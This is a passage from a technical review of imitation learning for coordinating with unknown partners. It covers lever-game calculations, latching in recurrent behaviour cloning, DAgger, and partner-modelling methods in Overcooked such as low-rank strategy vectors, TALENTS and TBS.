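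One of their test games has a similar safe option. Two agents that can't observe each other walk to the corners of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at A or B, and 8 if they meet at C or D. If one ends at A or B and the other at C or D, they earn 6, and any other mismatch earns nothing. The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. Suppose the partner is equally likely to head for A or B. An informed agent earns 10, an uninformed agent earns 6 by going to C, and a clone of the informed responders earns 5. Not knowing the partner therefore lowers the payoff by 4, and copying the informed responders lowers it by only 1 more.

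Cloning can fail even when the minimum coverage set contains only one policy. If the payoff of S in the lever game is raised from 0.8 to 1, S becomes a best response to both partners, and a player loses nothing by not knowing which partner it has. But L is an equally good response to A, and R to B. If the recorded responders happened to learn L and R, the clone still earns 0.58, and the whole shortfall of 0.42 comes from copying. The formal definition that Rahman and colleagues use has the same problem, because it requires only that no policy can be removed from the set. The pair L and R meets this requirement even though S alone would be enough.

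Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) use a stricter condition in *Who Needs to Know?*. They call two partners *strategically equivalent* if they have the same set of best responses, so that telling them apart can never help. In the altered lever game, A and B share the response S but are not equivalent, because L is good only with A.

Lauffer and colleagues then calculated these groups for small versions of Overcooked. In one kitchen, two cooks have seven time steps to put a tomato in a pot and then an onion exactly one step later. Partners fall into two groups, depending on who takes which vegetable. When the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six groups, because the cooks must also agree on the timing in advance. They conclude that an agent needs to know about its partner only where both must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Otherwise, it can watch what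 the partner does and respond.

### Conflicting responses in Coordination Ring

The most surprising result is for the Coordination Ring layout, where all the partners in the study fell into one group. An agent could play optimally without knowing which vegetable its partner would fetch, which pot it would use or which way round it would walk.

Wang and colleagues' cross-pairing test used the same layout but suggests the opposite. Responders scored highly only with their own partners, and none came close to being a common best response.

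The two results are compatible because the partners and the tasks differ. Lauffer and colleagues considered partners that respond well to the shared reward in every situation. Their game lasts 11 steps and only requires the cooks to put an onion and a tomato in the same pot, so nobody needs a dish. In *CooT*, the partners have private preferences and the cooks must also serve the soup. A dish-averse partner leaves the dishes to the ego agent, whereas another partner may fetch them itself.

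The cross-pairing test is good evidence that the recorded responders are specialised, but weaker evidence that their partners require conflicting behaviour. Lupu and colleagues point out that agents trained together learn to play well only in the situations they produce together. A new partner leads them into unfamiliar situations, where they may play badly even if a single policy could have handled both partners. Separating the two explanations would require training a single agent with several of these partners and comparing its return with each partner to the return of that partner's best response.

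Wang and colleagues also measured how differently the training and test partners act. Across 10,000 randomly sampled states, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action probabilities averaged 0.33, higher than the 0.30 between a random policy and the test partners. This confirms that the test partners are unfamiliar, but partners can act very differently and still have the same best response.

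## Does memory within an episode make a cloned policy adapt to its partner?

In principle, it does. A recurrent network takes in one observation per step and carries a summary of the episode forward, so recurrent cloning (BC-RNN) can base each action on everything that has happened so far. The partner acts throughout the episode, which makes the history evidence about its type. With $h$ standing for the episode so far, including the current state $s$, the mixture derived earlier becomes

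$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_i p(i \mid h)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s),$$

and the weights $p(i \mid h)$ shift as the evidence comes in.

At the first step, $h$ contains only the opening state. If that state looks the same with every partner, the clone treats all partners alike, just as a memoryless policy would. After that, the clone can act differently with different partners in the same state. Wang and colleagues point out that recurrent cloning has no record of earlier episodes from which to infer a partner's preferences, but an ideal recurrent clone can start to infer them during the current episode.

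The history also contains the ego agent's own moves. In the recordings, a responder suited to the partner made those moves, so they are strong evidence of who the partner was. When the clone plays, it chooses moves without being given its partner's identity, so its own moves provide no such evidence. The training data contains only the recorded moves, so the clone has no examples from which to learn this difference.

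### A lever game with noisy reports

We can calculate the damage by changing the lever game slightly. After each pull, the ego agent now sees a report of which lever its partner pulled instead of seeing its score. The report is correct 80% of the time. The responders match their partner's lever on 95% of pulls and pull the other lever on 5%. As before, 70% of games are with partner A, who always pulls L, and 30% are with partner B, who always pulls R.

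Suppose the clone pulls L and then sees a report of R. Its own pull says nothing about the partner, so only the report should count:

$$p(B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

But the clone has learned from games in which a responder made the pull. B's responder pulls L only 5% of the time and A's responder does so 95% of the time, and these probabilities enter the calculation:

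$$p(B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.95 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.012}{0.145} \approx 8\%$$

The report should have made B the likelier partner, but the clone's weight on B falls from 30% to 8%. The clone then pulls L again with probability 88%. The error grows with more evidence, and after three pulls of L, each followed by a report of R, the correct probability of B is 96% but the clone's is 0.4%.

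The clone adapts a little to its partner. On the second pull, averaged over all possible first pulls, it pulls L 73% of the time with partner A and 65% of the time with partner B. A policy that mixed the same responses using the correct belief would pull L 77% of the time with A and 48% with B.

### The two posteriors

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analyse this problem in general. Their learner copies an expert who can see a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode. The context can be anything that changes the rewards or the way the environment responds, and a fixed partner fits the description. With the partner type as the context, the clone's posterior after $t-1$ moves is

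$$p_{\text{clone}}(i \mid h_t) \propto p(i) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi_i^{br}(a_k \mid s_k)\, P_i(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k),$$

where $P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the partner is of type $i$. The correct posterior for an agent that chose its own moves is

$$p_{\text{correct}}(i \mid h_t) \propto p(i) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} P_i(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

They differ only in the factor $\pi_i^{br}(a_k \mid s_k)$, the probability that the demonstrator for partner $i$ would have made the ego agent's past moves. (Both formulas assume an opening state that is equally likely with every partner.)

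The result is *latching*, in which the policy repeats an early guess because it treats each repetition as new evidence for that guess. Swamy and colleagues note that developers of self-driving systems had already seen this with steering, braking and acceleration. A car that has just braked keeps braking because, in the recordings, a driver who had just braked usually had a reason to.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had earlier described the same error in *Shaking the foundations*, calling it "self-delusion". In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model of this expert correctly predicts a prize once it has seen which box the expert opens. The error arises when the model is used to act. If it chooses the box itself, it chooses at random and then predicts a prize with certainty,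 although the true probability is one half.

Ortega and colleagues treat the agent's own moves as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for actions set from outside the system. The agent can learn about the hidden cause from the effects of its move, but not from having made the move. The posterior therefore leaves out the demonstrator's probability of making each move, which gives the second formula above.

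They also printed three sample runs of each method on a slot machine with five arms. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. That arm paid out 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. When the policy counted its own pulls as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and collected only five payouts. When the policy treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm. Six runs are only an illustration, but Swamy and colleagues later tested the same idea much more widely.

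### When does a clone latch?

In the two-lever game, the clone latches because a pull of L shifts its odds more than a report of R does. Each pull of L multiplies the clone's odds on partner A by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while each report of R divides them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A clone stuck on L with partner B therefore becomes more confident that its partner is A with each typical pull. Occasional pulls of R and wrong reports slow this down but don't reverse it.

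The average change in the log odds gives an exact threshold. The clone can settle permanently on the wrong lever whenever the responders match their partners more reliably than the reports describe those partners. This can happen here because the responders match 95% of the time and the reports are right 80% of the time. If the responders matched only 75% of the time, the same reports would eventually correct any wrong guess. More reliable responders can therefore produce a worse clone. If they were perfect, only A's responder would ever pull L, so after a single pull of L the clone would act as if its partner were A for the rest of the episode.

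Swamy and colleagues found equally sharp transitions with five arms. One arm is correct in each episode, and each pull produces positive or negative feedback that is sometimes flipped. They varied how often the feedback was flipped and how often the expert made mistakes, ran 100 trials of each setting, and checked after 2,000 steps whether the learner made more mistakes than the expert. A learner with the correct posterior matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. A learner with the clone's posterior could go from success to failure with a slight change in either rate. Where this learner failed, it picked an arm at random and repeated it, so it was right in about one episode in five. It tolerated a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes, as the two-lever calculation suggests.

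Swamy and colleagues computed each learner's policy directly from its posterior instead of training a network, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak network can explain the failure. A perfectly fitted recurrent clone would latch in the same settings.

It is harder to say how often latching should happen in a game like Overcooked. That depends on whether the responders' moves or the partners' moves better distinguish the partner types. In many kitchen states every responder acts much the same way, so the ego agent's own moves add little false evidence. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the error to be negligible where observations reveal a lot about the hidden cause. Wang and colleagues' recurrent clone did slightly better on average in Overcooked than their memoryless one.

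### Memory made cloned robots worse

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated running robots. In the HalfCheetah task, a flat two-legged robot has to run at a target speed drawn at random for each episode. The expert sees the target, but the learner sees only whether its current speed is above or below the target. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot gets the target speed only after 200 steps. The target speed corresponds to the partner type.

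Cloning from the last five states and four actions gave a lower average return in both tasks than cloning from the current state alone, even though the longer input contains everything in the shorter one. In the recordings, a runner's last few actions predict its next action very well, but during play the last few actions in the input are the clone's own.

They also tested DAgger, which collects the expert's advice on situations the learner gets into. Adding history to DAgger caused no comparable drop in return, and given enough time in the episode, the version with history predicted the expert's actions better than the version without.

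The comparison between cloning and DAgger is less controlled than the comparison between short and long inputs. The clones learned from 25 recorded runs. In HalfCheetah, DAgger started with the same 25 and added 20 new ones in each of nine rounds. Computing time was equal, but DAgger had eight times as much data by the end. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a later robotics paper, avoids this problem by giving both methods the same number of expert labels, so that any difference must come from where the labels were collected. The extra data can't explain why history harmed cloning, however, since the clones with short and long inputs learned from the same 25 runs.

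Five steps is also a very short memory, and an Overcooked partner may need much longer to reveal a preference. These experiments don't test whether a clone with a longer memory would recover.

### Learning from one's own games

One simple remedy in the noisy lever game is to leave the agent's own pulls out of the history. The reports don't depend on which lever the agent pulls, so a clone that sees only the reports ends up with the correct belief. This doesn't work in a kitchen, where the state includes where the ego agent has walked and what it has picked up, so a network can infer its past moves even if the designer removes the actions from its input. It also fails with the five arms, where feedback is meaningless unless the agent remembers which arm it pulled.

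DAgger fixes the cause of the problem. The designer lets the current policy play, records what the demonstrator would have done at each step, adds these actions to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats. With an unknown partner, the demonstrator is the responder for whichever partner is in the game.

The learner has no information about its partner on the first pull, so it pulls L equally often with A and with B. Among games that begin with a pull of L and a report of R, as in the earlier example, 63% are therefore with B, and B's responder usually recommends R in those games. The retrained policy learns the correct mixture because its own first pull no longer indicates which partner it has.

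Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme in which the expert also gives advice on the learner's own games. They point out that DAgger is usually justified differently, as a way to stop small errors from leading the learner into unfamiliar states. That benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. The bias from a hidden cause, such as the partner's type, remains no matter how much data the learner has or how flexible its network is.

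Recordings alone can't supply these labels. If the learner pulls R where the recording has L, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with R doesn't help, because it probably comes from a game with a different partner. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of moves would have this problem, so Ortega and colleagues conclude that the designer must add assumptions about the hidden cause.

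*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses such assumptions to estimate the expert's average policy given the history, which is the mixture at the start of this section. Ordinary cloning can miss this target when a hidden disturbance affects both the expert's actions and the recorded history. The paper's method corrects for the disturbance without new games, by using older parts of the history that the disturbance does not affect. Latching is a different problem, because the partner's type influences the whole episode.

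DAgger is feasible for the best responses described earlier if the designer has kept the trained partners and responders, not just the recordings. Its labels may be poor, though, because a confused learner will lead the game into situations the responder never encountered in training.

### What the theory guarantees

Swamy and colleagues prove bounds on how far a learner's average reward per step can fall below the expert's as episodes become very long. For a learner trained on its own games, the shortfall is at most its eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. Early errors don't affect this bound, because a fixed number of bad steps barely changes the average over a long episode. If the history eventually identifies the partner and the learner's error goes to zero, its average reward matches the expert's.

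The bound for cloning sums the errors at every step, including early steps when the learner could not yet have known its partner. A clone can satisfy this bound and still do badly for the whole episode.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that cloning must do badly. Swamy and colleagues also give an example in which cloning does badly. A learner walks along a cliff, falls off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and earns nothing after a fall. The error shrinks to zero, but the sum of the errors grows without limit. This example shows that early mistakes can be permanent, but it has no hidden context. The evidence that *latching* makes them permanent comes from the five-armed experiment.

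Training on one's own games is not always better, either. Foster and colleagues showed that if the learner sees what the expert sees and can represent the expert's policy, plain cloning is already optimal in the worst case, and long episodes don't require more recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result but supposes that the expert sometimes errs and that the learner should match an error-free version of the expert. The number of recordings that cloning needs can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, while advice on the learner's own games keeps the growth polynomial. The half-trained responders in the *CooT* recordings could cause this kind of problem even with a known partner.

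### What advice on the learner's own games leaves out

A learner with the correct belief about its partner still copies responders that know the partner's type. In the noisy lever game, it draws a partner type from its current belief and plays the responder's move for that type. Ortega and colleagues identify this as Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. The learner never pulls the safe lever S, because no responder does.

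Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, limit how much this can cost. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner mixes the expert's responses according to its correct belief. Its return then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$2 \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_i p(i \mid h_t)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the learner's best guess about its partner is wrong at step $t$. For one pull in the original lever game, this probability is 0.3, so the bound on the loss is 0.6, and the true loss is 0.42. The bound is useful when the history soon identifies the partner and the probability falls close to zero.

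Song and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk and run from camera images. They compared DAgger, with an expert that knew the robot's exact physical state, against reinforcement learning from images alone. DAgger became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors, which made the hidden state harder to infer. Copying an expert trained with extra noise sometimes worked better.

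Recent work on language models faces the same problem of a teacher that knows more than its student. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model that can see extra material, such as a worked solution, corrects text written by the same model without that material. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a model with 1.7 billion parameters on partial answers that had gone wrong. The model could still reach the right answer in 77% of cases when it saw the solution, and in 37% when it didn't. The paper proves that the best student again averages the teacher's responses, and predicts that such training can make the student less certain. *DAPD* (2026) reports a different symptom, confident predictions without the information to support them. The problem eased when the student's side of the comparison received matching information, so a difference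 in information seems to be the cause in both cases.

An example in *PAST* (2026) shows that correcting the learner's belief can even remove something useful. A student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher knows the student's last bit in advance and recommends it at every position. A teacher following its own advice always succeeds, but each recommendation looks like a coin flip to the student, so the student learns nothing from it. A clone of the teacher's strings would do very well because it would latch, choosing the first bit at random and then repeating it.

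Something similar can happen in coordination. If a partner waits to see which side of the corridor the ego agent takes and then takes the other, the ego agent should stick to its early guess. Latching onto that guess is harmful when the partner has its own fixed preference and the guess was wrong.

Another approach is to limit what the demonstrators can see. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to play maze games while seeing only the area around their character, then trained a history-based clone on the unmasked images. Because the players had to search for the goal, the recordings contained exploration, and the clone did better on new mazes than a clone of players who had seen everything. In another task, people guided a robot arm to fit pegs into holes whose shape was masked, and the clone again did better with new shapes.

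Applied to partners, this would mean recording an agent that doesn't know its partner. The agent's moves would depend only on the history, so they would carry no hidden information for a clone to misread, and the agent would have a reason to pull S. Best responders that were each trained with a single partner can't be used for this. The designer would first have to train an agent that copes with many partners, and could then use that agent instead of cloning it.

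### Recurrent agents trained on reward

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) trains agents of this kind in Overcooked. The ego agent is a small recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, with no component for modelling partners. Its only training signals are the game's reward and some early bonuses for useful steps such as putting onions in the pot.

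The partners differ in how quickly they can do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A fast partner can act at almost every step, while the slowest has to wait about ten steps between actions. The ego agent has an extra action that tells the partner which job to do, so it benefits from finding out what the partner is good at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others: a network without memory, a recurrent agent trained with only one partner, and a recurrent agent trained with many partners but unable to assign jobs. Across five small kitchens, the main agent earned more reward than the memoryless agent and the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

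To find out what the network remembered, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the network's internal state. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the game went on, and it rose most for the main agent. They were least accurate for the agent that couldn't assign jobs, even less accurate than for the agent that had trained with only one partner. The agent therefore learned to encode its partner's abilities when it could use the information, and having varied partners and a memory was not enough.

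The ego agent's speed mattered for a similar reason. When the designers made it faster, it tended to settle on a policy that ignored the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. This policy is the reinforcement learning counterpart of always pulling S.

In a further experiment, a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through a 600-step episode. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the switch and the agent reassigned the new partner to the job it did better, which a latched policy could not have done. However, the agents had been trained for this, since half of their training episodes included a switch.

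Memory helped even when the ego agent couldn't see its partner. In a version where the agent saw only its own square, and partners differed in how often they acted at random, the recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. The recurrent agent trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and the memoryless agent delivered 1.08.

These results show that an ordinary recurrent network can identify useful facts about a partner within one episode. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the test partners had new combinations of speeds but used the same skills as the training partners, and some of the individual speeds appeared in both sets. A partner that refuses to touch dishes would be new in a different way. The study also didn't include a cloned agent, so we can't tell from it how much of the success is due to training on reward.

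Still, the two training methods favour remembering different information. Cloning favours anything that helps predict the responder's next move, and the responder's last few moves are often the easiest to use. In reinforcement learning, the network plays its own games during training, and repeating a wrong guess lowers its reward. Training therefore discourages repeated wrong guesses and favours remembering information about the partner only if it leads to better play.

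### Separating memory from training

The table quantifies each limit in the noisy lever game by giving the average score per pull for four policies. The last is the best possible policy with memory, which reinforcement learning could find in principle.

| Policy | First pull | Second pull | After many pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless clone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent clone | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the lever it locks onto |
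| Recurrent policy trained on its own games with the responders' advice | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Best policy with memory | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1 |

The second and third policies could use the same network and memory. They differ only in whose games supplied the training histories, so the training method causes latching. The remaining gap between the third and fourth policies arises because the third copies responders who know their partner. Those responders never pull S, and the learner also copies their occasional mistakes.

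Memory does impose one limit, because it is reset when an episode ends. BC-RNN then loses whatever it has learned about the partner, as would the other recurrent policies if their memory were also wiped. In the noisy lever game, an agent with the correct belief starts with a doubt of 0.30, which falls on average to 0.20 after one report, 0.14 after two and 0.10 after three. A new episode returns it to 0.30, even if the partner is the same.

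The effect of resetting memory after each episode depends on how long the ego agent takes to identify its partner, relative to the length of an episode. If a partner reveals its preference within the first few of several hundred steps, the reset hardly matters. It matters much more when the revealing event is rare, or when the ego agent has to commit to a plan at the start. With partner B, the recurrent clone pulls the right lever first in only 32% of episodes, and that figure is the same in the fiftieth episode as in the first. Raising it requires keeping a record from one episode to the next.

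## How can supervised learning be conditioned on the partner's type?

The simplest repair is to put back what pooling removed. The designer keeps the partner labels, adds the label $i$ to the policy's input and trains with the same loss as before. Every training example with input $(s, i)$ now comes from a single responder, so the mixture collapses to

$$\pi(a \mid s, i) = \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s)$$

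at each state that this responder visited. In the lever game, the labelled clone therefore earns the full score of 1 per pull and has no use for the safe lever.

A partner outside the recordings has no label. Designers usually encode a label as a row of zeros with a single 1, in a different position for each partner. If no training partner used a position, the weights attached to it keep their random starting values, and putting the 1 there produces a response that depends partly on those values. The designer could instead blank out the label in some of the training examples, so that the network learns what to do without one. From those examples, it learns the pooled mixture again, 70% L and 30% R.

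Even when a new partner plays exactly like A, the system still has to infer that label A fits. Chan and colleagues describe an older family of methods, such as PLASTIC, that keep a predefined list of teammate types, infer which one is present and switch to the matching policy. They argue that these methods work poorly when a teammate's behaviour is complex or missing from the list.

### Inferring a strategy from the partner's actions

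The mixture of expert responses mentioned earlier comes from *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, in which Shih and colleagues replace the list with a continuous range of strategies. The learner sees each partner's label $y$ but not its strategy $\phi$. The recordings are grouped by partner, and each entry holds the state, the expert's action and the partner's action. The paper assumes that the expert has already worked out $\phi$ from earlier play with that partner, and that a new partner's strategy comes from the same distribution as the training partners' strategies.

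At test time, the learner collects a record $D$ of the states it has met and what the new partner did in them. The mixture it should follow is

$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \int \pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi,$$

where $p(\phi \mid D)$ is the probability of each strategy given the partner's actions.

This belief does not latch, because the learner scores a strategy only by how well it predicts the partner's actions in each state, as recorded in $D$. The ego agent's own moves may have led to those states, but the learner never treats them as the choices of an informed expert. The weights are therefore the correct ones from the previous section. However, the responses still come from experts who knew their partners, so a learner in the lever game would again never pull S.

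### A vector for the partner and a matrix for the state

Learning a flexible model of strategies normally takes many partners, but the human Overcooked recordings cover only a few. Shih and colleagues therefore restrict the model severely. One network turns the partner's label into a short vector $\phi_y$ of $r$ numbers. A second network turns the state into a matrix $M(s)$ with $r$ rows and one column per action. Their product gives each action a score, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

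$$\pi(a \mid s, y) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi_y\, M(s)\big)_a$$

The paper calls this a *low-rank* model because, however many partners there are, their action scores in every state are combinations of the same $r$ patterns. Recommendation systems use a similar idea when they predict a viewer's ratings from a few numbers describing taste. According to the paper, this should work for partners too, because the game rules out most ways of playing and the remaining partners tend to resemble one another.

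The state also records whether the network is predicting the partner's move or the expert's, and both predictions use the same vector. Training fits the two networks to both players' actions by maximum likelihood. For a new partner, the learner starts from a random vector, freezes the state network and refits only the strategy part to the partner's observed actions. This also changes the expert's predicted responses, because they depend on the same vector, even though the learner has seen no expert play with this partner and receives no reward.

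A version of the lever game shows how the refitting works and where it can go wrong. Suppose each partner pulls its favourite lever 95% of the time and its responder pulls the same lever equally often. Without S, which nobody pulls, a single number $\phi$ is enough to describe the strategy. L gets a score of $1.5\phi$ and R a score of $-1.5\phi$, for both partner and responder. Partner A has $\phi = 1$ and partner B has $\phi = -1$. If a new partner pulls L on 75% of its turns, the best fit is $\phi \approx 0.37$, and the model has the ego agent pull L 75% of the time too.

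That policy scores 0.63 per pull, while always pulling L would score 0.75 and always pulling S would score 0.80. The model has interpolated between two best responses, but the best response to an intermediate partner may not lie between them.

Refitting also differs from the formula above because it finds one best-fitting vector instead of averaging over all the plausible ones. As a result, after a few observations the learner may commit to a strategy for which it has little evidence.

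### What refitting achieved

The first experiment was a bandit game with 1,000 states and ten actions. About 30% of the actions in each state are good, and two players score only if they simultaneously choose the same good action. Shih and colleagues trained 16 partners for the recordings and four for testing, using one algorithm with different random seeds. These partners turned out to have a simple structure, since the error in reproducing the 16 training policies barely changed as the vector grew from one number to three (38.4 to 37.9), fell to 22.1 with four, and then stayed level.

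The low-rank model adapted best to the four test partners, as measured by how well it predicted the expert's held-out actions. In this game, however, the expert does the same as the partner, so the model did not have to infer a separate response. The result is still useful because it shows that a model can predict a partner's behaviour in other states from a few observations.

Two other experiments measured reward. In the particle task, two players push a dot towards a target, and the dot moves by the sum of their pushes. This task again used 16 training partners and four test partners, and each method adapted using 200 time steps of play. In Overcooked, the training data were human games, with one player treated as the expert and the other as the partner. The table gives the average reward before and after adaptation.

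| Method | Particle task | Overcooked, five kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank model | 297 → 303 | 21 → 24 |
| Partner label added to the input | 274 → 300 | 23 → 21 |
| Separate modules for task and partner | 290 → 300 | 17 → 19 |
| Learned partner vector added to the input | 289 → 294 | 21 → 22 |
| Meta-learning (trained to adapt in one step) | 272 → 275 | 7 → 9 |

The gains from adaptation are small. In the particle task, the low-rank model improved by 6 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 4. For comparison, agents playing with their own training partners earned 313. The low-rank model's clearest advantage was its score before it knew anything about the partner. The label-input network started 23 points behind, as one might expect with a meaningless label, but adaptation brought it to within 3. In Overcooked, the label-input network had the highest score of the five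 before adaptation and then got worse, while the low-rank model rose from 21 to 24. Both models' scores there had a margin of error of 2.

The Overcooked test partners were also weak. Shih and colleagues had only recordings of the test players, so they trained clones on those recordings, and the clones performed poorly in unfamiliar states. If a delivery earned the usual 20 points, no method averaged much more than one soup. The experts were ordinary people recorded as player 0, not best responders, so these results provide little evidence of how the method would do with responders optimised for their partners.

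A study with 50 people tested the agents with human partners instead of cloned ones. Each person played ten 40-second games in Counter Circuit, two with each of the five methods, and the agents adapted using only the person's actions. In people's second game with each agent, the low-rank agent and its partner averaged 26 ± 2 points, significantly more than any other method. People had also practised by then, so the improvement from the first game to the second can't all be credited to the agent. Comparing the agents in the second game is fairer, because they all benefited from the practice. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that fitting a strategy vector helps, though 26 points is only slightly more than the score for one soup.

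Shih and colleagues point out that their agent never steers the interaction to learn more about its partner, which matters if the partner's behaviour becomes uninformative. For example, an agent that waits to see whether its partner will fetch a dish may learn nothing if the partner is waiting too.

### Finding types without labels

Training the low-rank model requires knowing which recordings share a partner. Kang and Narasimhan (2026) drop this requirement in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, which uses unlabelled recordings where each episode comes from one fixed policy. Their method gives every training episode its own code, a list of 64 numbers that adjusts a shared network mapping states to actions. For a new episode, it freezes the network and fits only the code to the observed state–action pairs, much as Shih and colleagues refit the strategy vector.

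They compared the fitted codes with codes from encoders that read the history directly. For a simulated hopping robot with long episodes, a simple classifier could identify the policy perfectly from the fitted codes, while the encoders' codes became less reliable. The fitted codes also did best at telling racing drivers apart, although accuracy was low for every method. In chess, the fitted codes did worse than some alternatives.

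An encoder can appear to recognise a policy by using a shortcut, such as detecting which states the policy visits, without learning how the policy acts in a given state. Kang and Narasimhan designed some of their tests to make such shortcuts fail. This would matter in a kitchen, where a new partner may change which states both cooks reach. They also found that a network could predict actions accurately even when its code did not separate the policies. Low imitation loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has identified its partner. None of these experiments involved coordination, so they support only the identification step.

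### Tracking a strategy during play

Later Overcooked methods, such as TALENTS, sort strategies into a few clusters and train a response to each. TALENTS first appeared in a short paper by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and then in a longer version, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025).

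The method starts from recorded games among a varied population of agents. An encoder compresses a stretch of one agent's play into a vector, and a decoder uses the vector and the current observation to predict that agent's next few actions. Training uses the recorded actions as targets, as in behaviour cloning. An algorithm then chooses the number of clusters and groups the vectors into them.

The ego agent learns its response by reinforcement learning, using the game's reward. In each training episode, the designer picks a cluster and uses the decoder to play a partner from it. The ego agent is given the cluster, which determines a fixed bonus or penalty for each action's score. Unlike the product $\phi_y M(s)$, this adjustment is the same in every state. It can still be reasonable because the actions are high-level ones such as "pick up a plate", and if the partner avoids plates, the ego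 agent may do better to favour that action in most situations.

With a new partner, every cluster $c$ predicts the partner's next action, and its weight rises or falls according to how probable it made the action $b_t$ that the partner actually took:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(b_t \mid c, o_t)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $K$ is the number of clusters and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The ego agent responds to the cluster with the largest weight. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule applied to the partner's actions. As with the strategy vector, the ego agent's own moves don't count as evidence.

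The term $\alpha/K$ gives every cluster a little weight at each step, in case the partner changes. Suppose partner A prefers lever L, partner B prefers lever R, and each pulls its preferred lever 95% of the time. If B replaces A after ten pulls of L, an agent with $\alpha = 0$ needs ten pulls of R to return to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it considers B more likely after two. Similarly, when a different partner took over halfway through an Overcooked episode, an agent without the extra term couldn't revise its belief and earned less in the second half.

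In the short paper, TALENTS averaged 431 points with held-out partners across four kitchens, against 323 for GAMMA and 195 for a common best response to a population. The comparison with GAMMA is more informative about type conditioning, because GAMMA also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into clusters. These scores aren't comparable with earlier ones, because the kitchens had expiring orders and bonuses for speed. In a study with 119 participants, TALENTS also scored significantly higher than both alternatives.

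The results varied by kitchen. In Forced Coordination, where each cook depends on the other, the common best response beat TALENTS whichever population supplied the training data. The longer paper suggests that many generated partners were too unskilled for the ego agent to earn much reward in training. When the training population had private preferences like those of the test partners, the two scored almost the same in the Ring kitchen, at 648 and 640, but TALENTS led in the two most open kitchens, by 842 to 470 and by 643 to 454.

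The longer paper also claims that with a truly novel partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. The theorem limits *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, but the algorithm's loss is the error in predicting the partner's actions. Predicting a partner nearly as well as the closest cluster does not guarantee that the response to this cluster will earn a good reward. For example, two partners can behave alike except at the one moment when the ego agent must choose a side of the corridor. In its list of limitations, the paper claims real generalisation only to partners that behave much like those in the training data.

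### Selecting a best response

Ni and colleagues, whose signalling game appeared earlier, group partners by the responses they require. Their method, TBS, begins with pairs of agents trained together. Write $J(A, B)$ for the return when the first agent of pair A plays with the second agent of pair B. The similarity of the pairs is

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{J(A, B) + J(B, A)}{J(A, A) + J(B, B)}.$$

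A value near 1 means that the pairs can exchange members with little loss in performance. In the lever game, exchanging the responders of A and B gives a similarity of 0, even if the two partners are alike in other ways. This measure is closer to what coordination requires than TALENTS's clusters, which depend on how partners act. But as with the cross-pairing test in Coordination Ring, a low value can result from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting responses.

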